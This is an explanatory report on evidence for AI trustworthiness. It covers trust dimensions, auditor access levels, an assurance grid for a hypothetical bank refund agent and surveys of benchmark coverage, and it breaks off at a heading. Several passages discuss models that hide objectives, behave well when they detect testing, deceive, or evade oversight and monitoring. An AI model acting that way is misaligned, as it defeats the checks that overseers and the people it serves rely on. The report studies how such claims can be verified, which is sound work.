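# Assurance evidence for AI systems, and the claims that still lack technical methods

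## What assurance is, and what trust in an AI system rests on

AI assurance means using evidence to measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system is trustworthy. Developers do this before releasing a system, and buyers, regulators and outside auditors do it for systems they did not build. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, compares the present state of the field with early civil engineering, when building a bridge was often easier than finding out what load it would carry. Similarly, people can often build a machine learning system before they can tell how far it deserves trust, and under what conditions.

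### Targets, claims and evidence

An assurance target is the thing someone wants assurance about. A hospital considering an AI system for reading mammograms might want assurance about the developer's training images, the model, the installed system together with the radiologists who use it, the company that maintains the system, or what happens to patients. Good evidence about one of these targets may have little bearing on another.

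A claim is a statement about a target, in a stated context, that could turn out to be false. An example is the claim that a system finds at least nine in ten of the cancers present in the women over 50 whom a particular hospital screens. Evidence is any observation or proof that bears on the claim. Tate recommends replacing general talk of trust with a finite list of such claims, each listed with the stakeholder who needs it and the confidence they require. An assurance case is the structured argument that connects the claims to the evidence.

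Much of the evidence comes from verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks it against its intended use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework, uses an international quality standard's definition of validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, add that validation has to take place under real conditions of use. Tate describes AI systems for medical images that helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice the same kind of system raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse.

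How much evidence is enough depends on who needs it. Tate calls a system assured when the responsible authority has enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. A regulator wants to know whether the system conforms to the law, a vendor wants to know whether the liability is acceptable, and a buyer wants to know whether the product is worth its price. These audiences also differ in what persuades them. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may have reassured passengers, but it was of no use to a regulator.

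Some definitions of assurance are wider. The one in *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, includes managing risk throughout a system's life. Under the narrower definition, repairing a fault is part of engineering, while assurance involves showing that the repair worked.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They argue that trust takes more than predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, an employee can predict the punishment, and so keeps quiet rather than trusting the boss.

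Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) write in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that somebody is trustworthy if there are good reasons to trust them with a particular task or range of tasks. Tate gives a functional version for AI, on which a trustworthy system dependably does its job well, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and works with people so that they dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that requires its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom fails the last condition, however good its software is the rest of the time.

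People's trust in a system often doesn't match how trustworthy it is. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people rely on automatic systems, describes two such mismatches. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first error overtrust and the second distrust, and they call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Checking whether trust is calibrated therefore requires measuring both people's trust and what the system can do.

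Mehrotra and colleagues found that the papers in their review conflated trust with trustworthiness. Some papers asked people to rate their trust on a scale, and others counted how often people's answers agreed with the system's. Both methods yield facts about users. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten applicants for US food assistance, who tried out a language-model assistant for benefits questions. Participants often preferred the AI or a human caseworker without clear evidence about either. Such a study can support a claim about how people regard an assistant, but not the claim that its advice is correct.

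Some philosophers object that talk of trusting machines is a category error, because trust involves beliefs about motives and commitments, which AI systems do not have. On this view, people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a bridge. Manzini and colleagues grant that AI systems lack the motives of a full moral agent, but they defend the concept of trust for two reasons. People can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting the people who built and checked it. Mere reliance also presupposes regular behavior, which complex and opaque AI systems often lack. Assurance does not require settling this dispute, because it concerns the reasons for relying on a system, whether or not that reliance counts as trust. Good assurance also reduces the need for trust. For example, a patient who knows nothing of a surgeon's character can still have confidence in the hospital's licensing and certification.

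### The grounds on which something can deserve trust

A trust dimension is one of the separate reasons something can deserve trust. Several lists of these dimensions are in use, and they were written for different purposes.

Mayer and colleagues explain one person's trust in another within an organisation by the other's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a specific domain, so a firm may trust a brilliant analyst with its figures but not with its most important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable, so a manager who consistently pursues profit at all costs lacks integrity if the person rejects that principle. In their example, a mentor with ability and integrity but no attachment to an employee might use the employee's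 confession of mistakes in whatever way helps the company most, while a kind mentor without ability might wreck the employee's career by accident. Because all three factors are perceptions held by the person who trusts, an assessor who uses them in assurance has to turn each into a question of fact about the target.

Lee and See adapted the idea to automation, to help designers prevent overtrust and distrust. Their dimensions are performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people use it as intended). They match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. The match is loose, because an algorithm can suit its task without following any principle that a user would endorse, and a designer's intent can conflict with the user's interest.

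Manzini and colleagues examine this conflict of interest in AI assistants that act on a user's behalf. They reduce the list to competence and alignment, where alignment with the user's values and interests covers both integrity and benevolence. They consider each dimension separately for the assistant and its developer. In their example, a user thinks of a holiday-booking assistant as a friend who knows their tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The assistant may be highly competent and do just what its developer intended, but the user's trust is still misplaced.

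Standards bodies list the characteristics of trustworthy systems to give organisations a shared vocabulary for managing risk and specifying products. NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence. The two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, wrote their list for information technology in general. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and gives fifteen example characteristics.

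| List | Made for | Can it do the job? | How does it work, and by what principles? | Whose interests does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Trust between two people in an organisation | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Lee and See | Reliance on automation | Performance | Process | Purpose |
| Manzini and colleagues | Users' trust in AI assistants and their developers | Competence | Alignment | Alignment |
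| NIST | Managing the risks of AI | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience | Transparency and accountability; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; fairness, including control of harmful bias | No entry |
| ISO/IEC | Vocabulary for information technology | Accuracy, availability, quality, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, usability | Accountability, authenticity, controllability, integrity, privacy, transparency | No entry |

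The NIST and ISO/IEC items fit these columns only roughly, and even where the words match, the meanings may differ. "Integrity" in the ISO/IEC vocabulary means that nobody has altered data without authority, or that a system is accurate and complete. A model file can meet this definition even if the model deceives its users.

Even lists written for similar purposes are hard to match up. Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 frameworks and reports and merged them into 11 categories with 66 specific needs. They found that a well-known 2020 synthesis of 36 frameworks pairs safety with security, while NIST's list of characteristics treats safety alone and pairs security with resilience. The synthesis also includes human control of technology and the promotion of human values among its main themes, but NIST's framework includes only pieces of each, under other headings.

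The engineering lists tend to lack benevolence, or alignment. Fairness comes near it but concerns how a system treats different people, and the holiday assistant could treat everybody equally while overcharging them all. Controllability is a partial substitute, because it concerns whether a human can intervene, whatever the system is pursuing. The ISO/IEC definition leaves room for alignment, since a user may well expect an assistant to act in the user's interest, but it also requires that somebody can verify the expectation with objective evidence. That requirement may explain part of the omission, because standards writers can cite accepted measures of accuracy or availability but not of benevolence. Outside the standards bodies, one of the schemes that Ward and colleagues reviewed names "benevolent" among the virtues of a system. Research on users has kept the dimension too. Jo and colleagues,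 for example, sorted their interviews by competence, integrity and benevolence.

### Access levels

What an assessor can learn about these dimensions depends on the access level, meaning how much of the system the assessor may see. With access to outputs only, often called black-box access, the assessor sends inputs and records what comes back. With access to documents, the assessor can also read design specifications, descriptions of the training data, internal test results and contracts. With access to weights and activations, often called white-box access, the assessor can examine the numbers that make up the model and the intermediate values it computes while it runs.

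Of the three bases of trust in Lee and See's scheme, performance is visible in a system's outputs, process lies mostly inside the system, and purpose lies largely in the developer's plans and records. Lee and See describe how people usually infer the mechanism from performance, and the designer's intent from the mechanism. Either inference can be wrong. An assessor with black-box access to the holiday assistant could compare its bookings with the best offers on the market and find that certain hotels turn up too often. The cause might be paid placement or a quirk of the training data. The contracts would largely settle which, but the developer holds them. Manzini and colleagues describe this as an information asymmetry, in which users rarely know what a system optimises for or which safety checks its developer has carried out.

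### When a method counts as established

Access is of little use without a sound method. As a working standard, a method is established if it has a published procedure and known error rates, and an independent party can repeat it. This convention for sorting evidence is stricter than much current practice, and neither ISO nor NIST defines "established" this way.

The calibration of a weighing scale meets the standard. A laboratory loads the scale with reference masses whose values it knows through a chain of comparisons ending at a national standard. It follows a public procedure, records how far each reading falls from the known value, and states the remaining uncertainty. A second laboratory with its own reference masses can do the same and should agree within that uncertainty. The result supports a narrow claim about the scale, but doesn't show that a shopkeeper using it charges customers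 correctly.

This example depends on reference masses, whose values are already known. Learning how often a method errs likewise requires testing it on cases where the truth is known by other means. Such cases exist for the competence of a mammogram reader, because biopsies and later diagnoses show which patients had cancer. They are much harder to obtain for alignment, because somebody would first have to know what a system is disposed to do without relying on the method being tested.

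Research on trustworthiness often falls short of the standard at an earlier point, because it includes no explicit verification or validation. This was true of 34 of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed. The other nine most often used surveys, which measure people's opinions. The review also shows how much work repeatability takes. Three researchers independently classified a quarter of the papers, and their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement reached 0.91 after they discussed and corrected their discrepancies, but that figure no longer indicates how far separate readers would agree unaided.

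A claim can therefore lack evidence for several reasons. There may be no method for checking it, or only a method that nobody has validated. Even when a sound method exists, the assessor may lack the necessary access, or access may be sufficient but nobody does the work. These gaps call for different remedies. An ordinary auditor with permission to see a developer's accounts could determine whether it has sold placement in its holiday assistant. It is harder to determine whether the assistant's model acquired a preference in training that the developer never intended, and this cannot be done from accounts.

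## How assurance targets are mapped onto dimensions of trust

An assessor can find out which claims lack evidence, and why, by drawing a grid with a row for each assurance target and a column for each trust dimension. Each cell holds the claim that the target deserves trust on that dimension and the state of the evidence for it.

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write, to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the account, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to staff. The bank rents the model from a supplier and has hired an outside assessor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) favours outside assessors because they have fewer conflicts of interest. Its framework also provides for assessments at several points in a system's life, so the bank should expect to fill in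 the grid more than once.

### Drawing up the grid

The assessor begins by listing the targets. The bank has five: the past refund cases on which the supplier fine-tuned the model (trained it further); the model; the deployed agent with its instructions, tools and spending limit; the bank as an organisation; and the effect on customers. A coarser list can hide faults. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, a report from a non-profit coalition and a company that sells AI testing, describes a legal research assistant whose answers were faithful to the documents it retrieved, but which often failed to retrieve the most relevant ones. The testers could locate the fault because they had measured retrieval and answering separately.

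Four dimensions are enough for the refund agent. Competence means doing the job well, and integrity means keeping to the bank's published refund rules and treating like cases alike. Security means that nobody without authority can alter or steer the target, and benevolence means that it serves the customers' interests as well as the bank's. Longer lists soon become unmanageable. Mapping five targets onto the 66 specific needs in the synthesis by Ward and colleagues would make 330 cells. Partnership on AI and Resaro aim for about fifteen indicators for a given use, and choose ones that are independent of one another so that a high score for accuracy cannot hide a low one for robustness.

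The assessor then writes a checkable claim for each cell, which laws seldom supply. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) observe that rules such as the EU's AI Act do not come with techniques for developers, so somebody has to translate the legal standards into system requirements. The translation also differs between systems. Fairness in a chatbot may concern biased language, while in a computer vision system it usually concerns error rates for different groups of people. For the refund agent, "competent" might become the claim that the agent pays at least 95 in 100 valid requests for under £200 without help from staff. The right number depends on how many wrongly refused customers the bank is prepared to accept, so no test can determine it.

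Once the claim is stated, the assessor can identify the evidence that would support it. Here, the assessor could run the agent on 1,000 past requests that experienced staff have judged valid. If the agent pays 970 of them, the true payment rate for similar requests is probably between 96% and 98%, which supports the claim. The choice of evidence is often less obvious. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) points out that software engineers lack consistent descriptions of assurance techniques, which makes it hard to choose between them on principle. It proposes a "field guide" in which people could look up which techniques establish a given property with the confidence they need.

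Each kind of evidence requires a certain kind of access, so the assessor compares the access needed with the access available. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list the access each technique needs. Running a test set requires only the ability to send queries. Attacks that use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output, require access to the model's internals. Examining the training data requires what they call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code and data from the system's development and deployment. Full access to a model's weights does not include the training data, so the levels of access cannot be ranked on a single scale. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes the same omission, and treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it yields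 concrete evidence about the particular system.

Evaluators also need information and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access by how much of the model evaluators can reach, what they learn about it, and how long they have. Its levels range from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Grey-box access falls between the two and reveals some of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigned to possible next words. The paper reports that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator may therefore have permission to run a test but no time to repeat it or fix its bugs.

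The last step is to grade the cell. Most schemes use a few ranked grades. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), for instance, grades governance instruments as "none", "partial" or "strong" on seven dimensions, and gives NIST's risk management framework a "partial" for assurance. Such a grade shows how much is missing but not why.

### Four types of gap

A grade is more useful if it includes the gap type, which is the reason evidence is missing: no method exists, the method has not been validated, access is missing, or the method is not used.

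An assessor can tell these gaps apart by imagining unlimited access, staff and money. If nobody would know how to check the claim even then, no method exists. If a method exists but nobody knows how often it errs, it is not validated. If a sound method exists but the assessor isn't allowed to see what it requires, the gap is one of access. Otherwise, somebody could check the claim now, but nobody has.

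A claim can have several gaps at once, and one can cause another. For example, researchers cannot learn how often a technique for inspecting models gives wrong results if developers never let them test it on a model with known faults. In such cases, it helps to record which gap has to close first.

Here is the bank's grid with six of its cells filled in.

| Target | Competence | Integrity | Security | Benevolence |
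|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past refund cases used for fine-tuning | The cases include no decision that the bank later reversed. **Access is missing** | | | |
| Model | | | | The model has no hidden tendency to refuse valid requests when this saves the bank money. **No method exists** |
| Deployed agent | The agent pays at least 95 in 100 valid requests for under £200 without help from staff. **No gap** | | The agent runs the same version of the model that the assessor tested. **Method is not validated** | |
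| Bank | | Staff retest the agent after every change to the model or the refund rules. **No gap** | | |
| Effect on customers | | Customers who write in imperfect English get the refunds they are owed as often as other customers do. **Method is not used** | | |

The claim about past cases is easy to check in principle. Somebody would only have to compare the cases the supplier chose, from those the bank gave it, with the decisions the bank later reversed. But the supplier treats its selection as a trade secret.

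The claim that a system has no hidden tendency is an absence claim, and ordinary tests cannot settle it because a model might behave well whenever it detects a test. Researchers have had some success at finding hidden objectives that other researchers planted in a model, but showing that a model has no hidden objectives is a different task.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists whether the agent runs the tested version as an open question. It describes a possible method that uses trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that protect whatever runs inside them. After testing the model in such an environment, the assessor obtains a certificate for that exact version and puts it in a public registry. Each later answer to a customer comes with its own certificate, which will not match the registered one if the supplier has changed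 the model. Reuel and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how secure these environments are on specialised AI chips, because independent testers have hardly examined them. They add that suppliers may update models more often than anyone audits them.

The two remaining claims depend on the bank's own records. To check the retesting, the assessor takes the log of changes from the past year and looks for a dated test result for each change. The bank has opened both records, so this claim has no gap. The bank could just as easily check how each group of customers fares, but so far nobody has. Staff would take a sample of refused requests from each group and decide them again without knowing who wrote them or what the agent did. The agent's good overall score cannot replace this check, because a small group of customers can do badly without much effect on an average.

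Fourteen cells are still blank. Some need a claim that nobody has written yet, while others may be combinations that make no sense, since it is hard to say what benevolence would mean for a set of old refund cases. The assessor should mark which kind each blank cell is, or a reader may assume that it means there are no problems.

Now suppose the bank's board sees only colours, with two green cells and four red ones. The directors conclude that they know too little about the model, and they pay the supplier for full access to its weights. This access closes none of the four gaps. The weights do not contain a list of the fine-tuning cases. An expert could search them for a hidden tendency but could not show that there is none. The weights also do not show which version is answering customers at a given moment, and having access to them does not get the refused requests reviewed.

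Each gap has a cheaper or more suitable remedy. A contract clause could require the supplier to provide the list of cases, and the sample of refusals would probably take no more than a few days of staff time. The certificates need independent testing, which the bank can ask for but is unlikely to do itself. The bank can avoid relying on the claim about the hidden tendency, for instance by sending every refusal to a member of staff.

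A single score would similarly mislead the board. Two supported claims out of six makes 33%, but the bank could raise the figure to 50% by splitting the retesting claim into three easy ones. Partnership on AI and Resaro also reject composite scores, because they add up "apples and oranges", and instead grade each indicator separately from A to E. When Resaro tested a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about crime statistics in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the minister who had to decide on its release received twelve grades.

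### Three published designs

Reuel and colleagues, Resaro, and Seth and Sankarapu (*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, 2026) have each published a map of this kind. They built the maps for different purposes, and none has quite the same rows and columns as the bank's grid.

| Design | What it maps | What it sets this against | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|---|
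| Reuel and colleagues | Data, compute, models and algorithms, deployment | Six capacities for governing AI | Open technical problems |
| Resaro | Thirteen objects in three layers | The properties that matter for each object | The documents and records needed to judge each property |
| Seth and Sankarapu | 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments | The access that an instrument's accepted evidence presumes | A colour for whether independent verifiers can do the checking |

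Reuel and colleagues wanted to show researchers where governments lack technical tools. Their grid sets capacities, which are things people need to be able to do, against targets. Four capacities (assessment, access, verification and security) apply to each target separately. The other two, turning policy goals into technical requirements and monitoring the AI industry as a whole, apply across all the targets. They developed the grid through literature searches and discussions with experts. An initial focus group of five suggested adding the targets, and more than 30 researchers and practitioners helped refine the categories. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to test the grid against.

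Their distinction between assessment and verification helps when writing claims. Assessment is finding something out, such as what data a developer used to train a model. Verification is confirming or refuting a specific claim, such as that the developer trained this model on this dataset. The bank's claim about its past cases concerns the supplier's list, and even if the list is clean, the supplier might have trained the model on other data. Reuel and colleagues describe a published protocol for proving what a developer trained a model on, but it can miss small amounts of added data and requires the developer to reveal its data, weights and code to the verifier.

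Reuel and colleagues give access its own row in their grid, which keeps problems of obtaining access separate from problems of method. The grid has no row or column for organisations. They left out organisational processes because these mostly raise non-technical questions, so the bank's duty to retest its agent would have no obvious place in the grid.

Resaro's *What Can You Actually Assure in AI?* gives a full layer of its map to the management of the organisation that uses the system. The other two layers cover the technical system and its effects on people. Every object in the map has properties, such as completeness or independence, and inputs, which an assessor needs to judge those properties. Resaro's *The Full Inventory* names four objects in the management layer, six in the technical layer and three in the effects layer. It calls for three levels of scrutiny: whether the object exists,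 whether it is good enough, and whether people keep it up to date and act on it. An assessor of the bank's complaints procedure would check that the procedure exists, that customers with little digital experience can use it, and that patterns in the complaints lead the bank to change the agent.

This is much broader than the usual view of assurance as model testing. Resaro also has a commercial interest in defining assurance broadly, although the bank's example suggests that the wider scope is justified. The levels of scrutiny expose neglected work better than they expose weak methods. For example, an assessor might find a thorough, up-to-date red-team report, which records deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and still not know how often such attempts miss a serious fault.

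### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, ask whether outsiders can check the claims that AI laws and guidelines depend on. Their inventory covers 17 governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions, plus four others for comparison, including a California bill that the governor vetoed.

For each instrument *i*, they define *Aᵢ* as the level of access that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and *Vᵢ* as the level that independent verifiers can currently achieve. Both are positions on a five-step scale:

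behavioural < outside-the-box < grey-box < white-box < state-embedded

Behavioural access means outputs only, and state-embedded access means that a government does the checking under its legal powers, as in China. The audit gap is the interval [*Vᵢ*, *Aᵢ*]. If a law presumed white-box evidence and verifiers could see only outputs, the gap would stretch from behavioural to white-box. A colour indicates how serious the gap is:

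- Green means that *Vᵢ* ≥ *Aᵢ*, so verifiers have all the access they need.
- Amber means that *Vᵢ* < *Aᵢ*, but that structured access could close the gap. Structured access is deeper than outputs alone, with contracts and secure computing environments to limit it.
- Red means that *Vᵢ* < *Aᵢ*, and that the tools verifiers now use at scale cannot close the gap.

Seth and Sankarapu set *Vᵢ* at the highest level routinely available to four evaluators (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) under voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025. Some evaluators have since had more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). This would still count as black-box access under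 Charnock and colleagues' scheme, because a chain of thought is part of the model's output.

In the full inventory, sixteen instruments are amber, three are red, and a United Nations resolution has no colour. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, is part green and part amber. It is partly green because it mostly covers properties that show up in outputs, such as robustness against specified inputs.

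Seth and Sankarapu explain the pattern by the type of claim:

| Type of claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed |
| A hidden objective is absent | Insufficient | Needed |
| Deception is absent | Insufficient | Needed |

The argument for the lower half of this table is that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it. A clean test record is evidence of "no hidden objective" only to the extent that such a record is more likely when there is no hidden objective. If a model hides its objective perfectly, a clean record is equally likely either way and provides no evidence. A real model might hide its objective badly, in which case a clean record is some evidence, but nobody can say how much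 without knowing how often tests catch models with hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that they would have to revise their view if evaluators began to catch such failures routinely with behavioural tests.

The table has no row for inability claims, which state that a model lacks a capability, although the paper's main examples include limits on catastrophic capability. Testers can disprove such a claim by getting the model to perform the dangerous task, but if the model fails, they may simply have tried the wrong approach.

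The chart's colours are harder to defend than the table. Eight of the amber instruments, including NIST's framework and Japan's guidelines, presume only behavioural access. Verifiers already have that, so by the stated rule all eight should be green. Five instruments presume behavioural tests plus documents, but four are amber and the fifth, California's law on frontier AI (SB-53), is red, a difference that access cannot explain. Seth and Sankarapu explain the red rating by noting that behavioural tests and documents cannot verify the absence of hidden objectives, even for a verifier who has both. The chart therefore presents a missing method as a problem of access. The paper is also inconsistent about what SB-53 presumes, since one of its diagrams places the law at grey-box access and beyond.

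The five-step scale adds to the confusion. Seth and Sankarapu attribute it to Casper and colleagues, whose scheme has no state-embedded level and treats outside-the-box access as a separate kind that can accompany any of the others. One auditor might have a model's weights but no training data, and another the data but no weights. Each can do things the other cannot, which a ranking would not capture.

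Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that their coding is partly normative. Reading *Aᵢ* from a legal text is meant to be descriptive, but setting *Vᵢ* involves judging what verifiers ought to be able to obtain. They also say that they checked only four of the 21 rows against primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their text counts four red rows, but the inventory has three. They report that their main finding, that no instrument is green for all its claims, still holds when they recolour five disputed rows. This is unsurprising, because the finding rests on the argument about absence claims and hardly depends on how anyone codes a particular law.

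The laws themselves may not make these claims. By Seth and Sankarapu's account, SB-53 requires developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents. They derive the claim that a model has no hidden objectives in the next step of their coding, by asking what would have to be true for such a report to be meaningful. They concede that many legislators may have chosen to regulate the process because nobody can fully verify the outcome. A different coder could have derived a more modest claim from the same law, such as that the developer carried out the assessment it describes, which an auditor with the right documents could check.

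The remedy therefore depends on which claim is in the cell. Seth and Sankarapu write that for detecting deception, "the methodology exists, but the access to run it does not", and they propose a pilot in which outside verifiers would reproduce such results. They also argue that research on model internals is too immature to verify the absence of hidden objectives, regardless of access. These statements are compatible, because catching deceptive answers in a set of prepared scenarios is a much narrower task than ruling out every hidden objective. But a regulator who sees only a red cell beside the name of a law cannot tell whether to demand more access, pay for research or ask developers for a more modest claim.

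## What surveys of benchmarks, reports and audit tools find missing

The bank's grid covers one system. Researchers have also looked for gaps across the whole field by counting what popular tests cover, what developers report about their models, and what tools auditors have. A method may exist even when such a count is zero, because it may be in use somewhere the researchers did not look.

### Popular benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

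A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the code has developers of the most capable models assess at least four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The code also lists capabilities and propensities that can contribute to such risks. Prandi and colleagues worked with 13 capabilities, such as using tools, and nine propensities, such as hallucinating (presenting false information as fact).

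The study took five of its six benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, excluding those that test only coding or mathematics. MMLU, by far the largest, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA contains questions meant to elicit false statements, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and Big Bench Hard collects tasks that were once difficult for models. The sixth benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be harder than earlier tests, had not been reported by any of the five developers. Together the six contain 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each question and listed the capabilities and propensities it tested.

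Prandi and colleagues calculated the share of each benchmark's code-relevant questions that fell into each category, then averaged the shares across the six benchmarks so that MMLU would not dominate the result. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination, 31.2% unreliable performance and 17.2% discriminatory bias. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can count in several categories. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, autonomous AI research and development, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. Autonomy had five questions, CBRN capabilities 17 and offensive cyber capabilities 31.

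To check the sorting, researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand, sampling them roughly in proportion to the size of each benchmark, with at least 30 from each. They compared three language models with these labels and used the one that agreed best. Its agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

These scores mostly describe the common categories. If only five questions in almost 195,000 concern autonomy, a sample of 597 will probably contain none, and the check cannot show whether the model would label one correctly. Even if the human labellers found no question about evading oversight in the sample, such questions could make up about 0.5% of the whole set, or nearly 1,000 questions. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zero counts would hold despite a fair amount of labelling error. They are probably right, if only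 because nobody would expect a law or chemistry exam to test whether a model hides its actions from its monitors.

The large counts are less reliable than the zeros. MMLU supplies 88,648 of the hallucination questions because a wrong answer to any factual question counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues themselves object that this confuses not knowing something with making something up. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human intent test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1,852 count as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number count as testing hallucination. This looks like a classification error, since the benchmark is an academic exam.

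The code does not link categories to risks, so the counts also depend on how the researchers did so. By their count, 88.2% of questions relate to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is this high only because it includes questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive people, which is about as small a share as for loss of control.

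### Tests outside the six benchmarks

Prandi and colleagues wanted to know whether the evidence developers commonly publish would satisfy the code, and their choice of benchmarks is reasonable for that purpose. They did not count the specialised and often confidential evaluations that developers also commission from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, though they acknowledge that these exist. They also left out a benchmark from their own survey of developers' documents, on which OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported results. The survey lists it as SecureBio, the name of an organisation that works on biological risks. The count of 17 questions on CBRN capabilities therefore understates even the public evidence.

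The paper's count does not support its conclusion that there are "no established methods" for detecting the emergence of self-replication or autonomous AI research. The count covers six benchmarks, chosen because many developers use them, so it cannot show what specialists can test.

Wider searches in 2026 found more coverage than the earlier count. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates benchmark coverage of autonomy and control as moderate to high, and coverage of risks from several AI systems acting together as high. Collusion and poor coordination, which had no questions in the earlier count, are both risks from systems acting together. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents over several turns of conversation, includes a set of loss-of-control scenarios that follows the EU code's category. Attacks succeeded in 94% of these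 scenarios.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the code's four risks and ran them on 18 models. They chose benchmarks to fit the risks, so each risk was certain to have some items. Their index shows that relevant public tests exist, but not how often developers use them. Loss of control still has the thinnest coverage. Two language models graded the answers that a fixed rule could not score, and only 550 of the 12,039 answers graded by both concerned loss of control, compared with 6,605 for manipulation. Human raters checked a sample of these grades, but the sample included only five answers on loss of control.

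*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Two were designed so that they could reveal unforeseen risks, and only 72 state which risks they leave out. For 166, the main or only result is a proportion of passes and failures, typically without a confidence interval, so few of the benchmarks could meet the standard for an established method, which requires known error rates. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that different benchmarks for AI agents can lead to contradictory conclusions.

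Another weakness of counting questions is that it gives every question the same weight. TruthfulQA's 738 questions on hallucination were written to expose models' mistakes, but they barely affect a count that also includes MMLU's 88,648. A long task in which an agent could disable its monitoring would count as one question, although it might reveal more about loss of control than any number of exam questions.

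People who see only the scores may not notice such limits. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

### What developers report and what outsiders find

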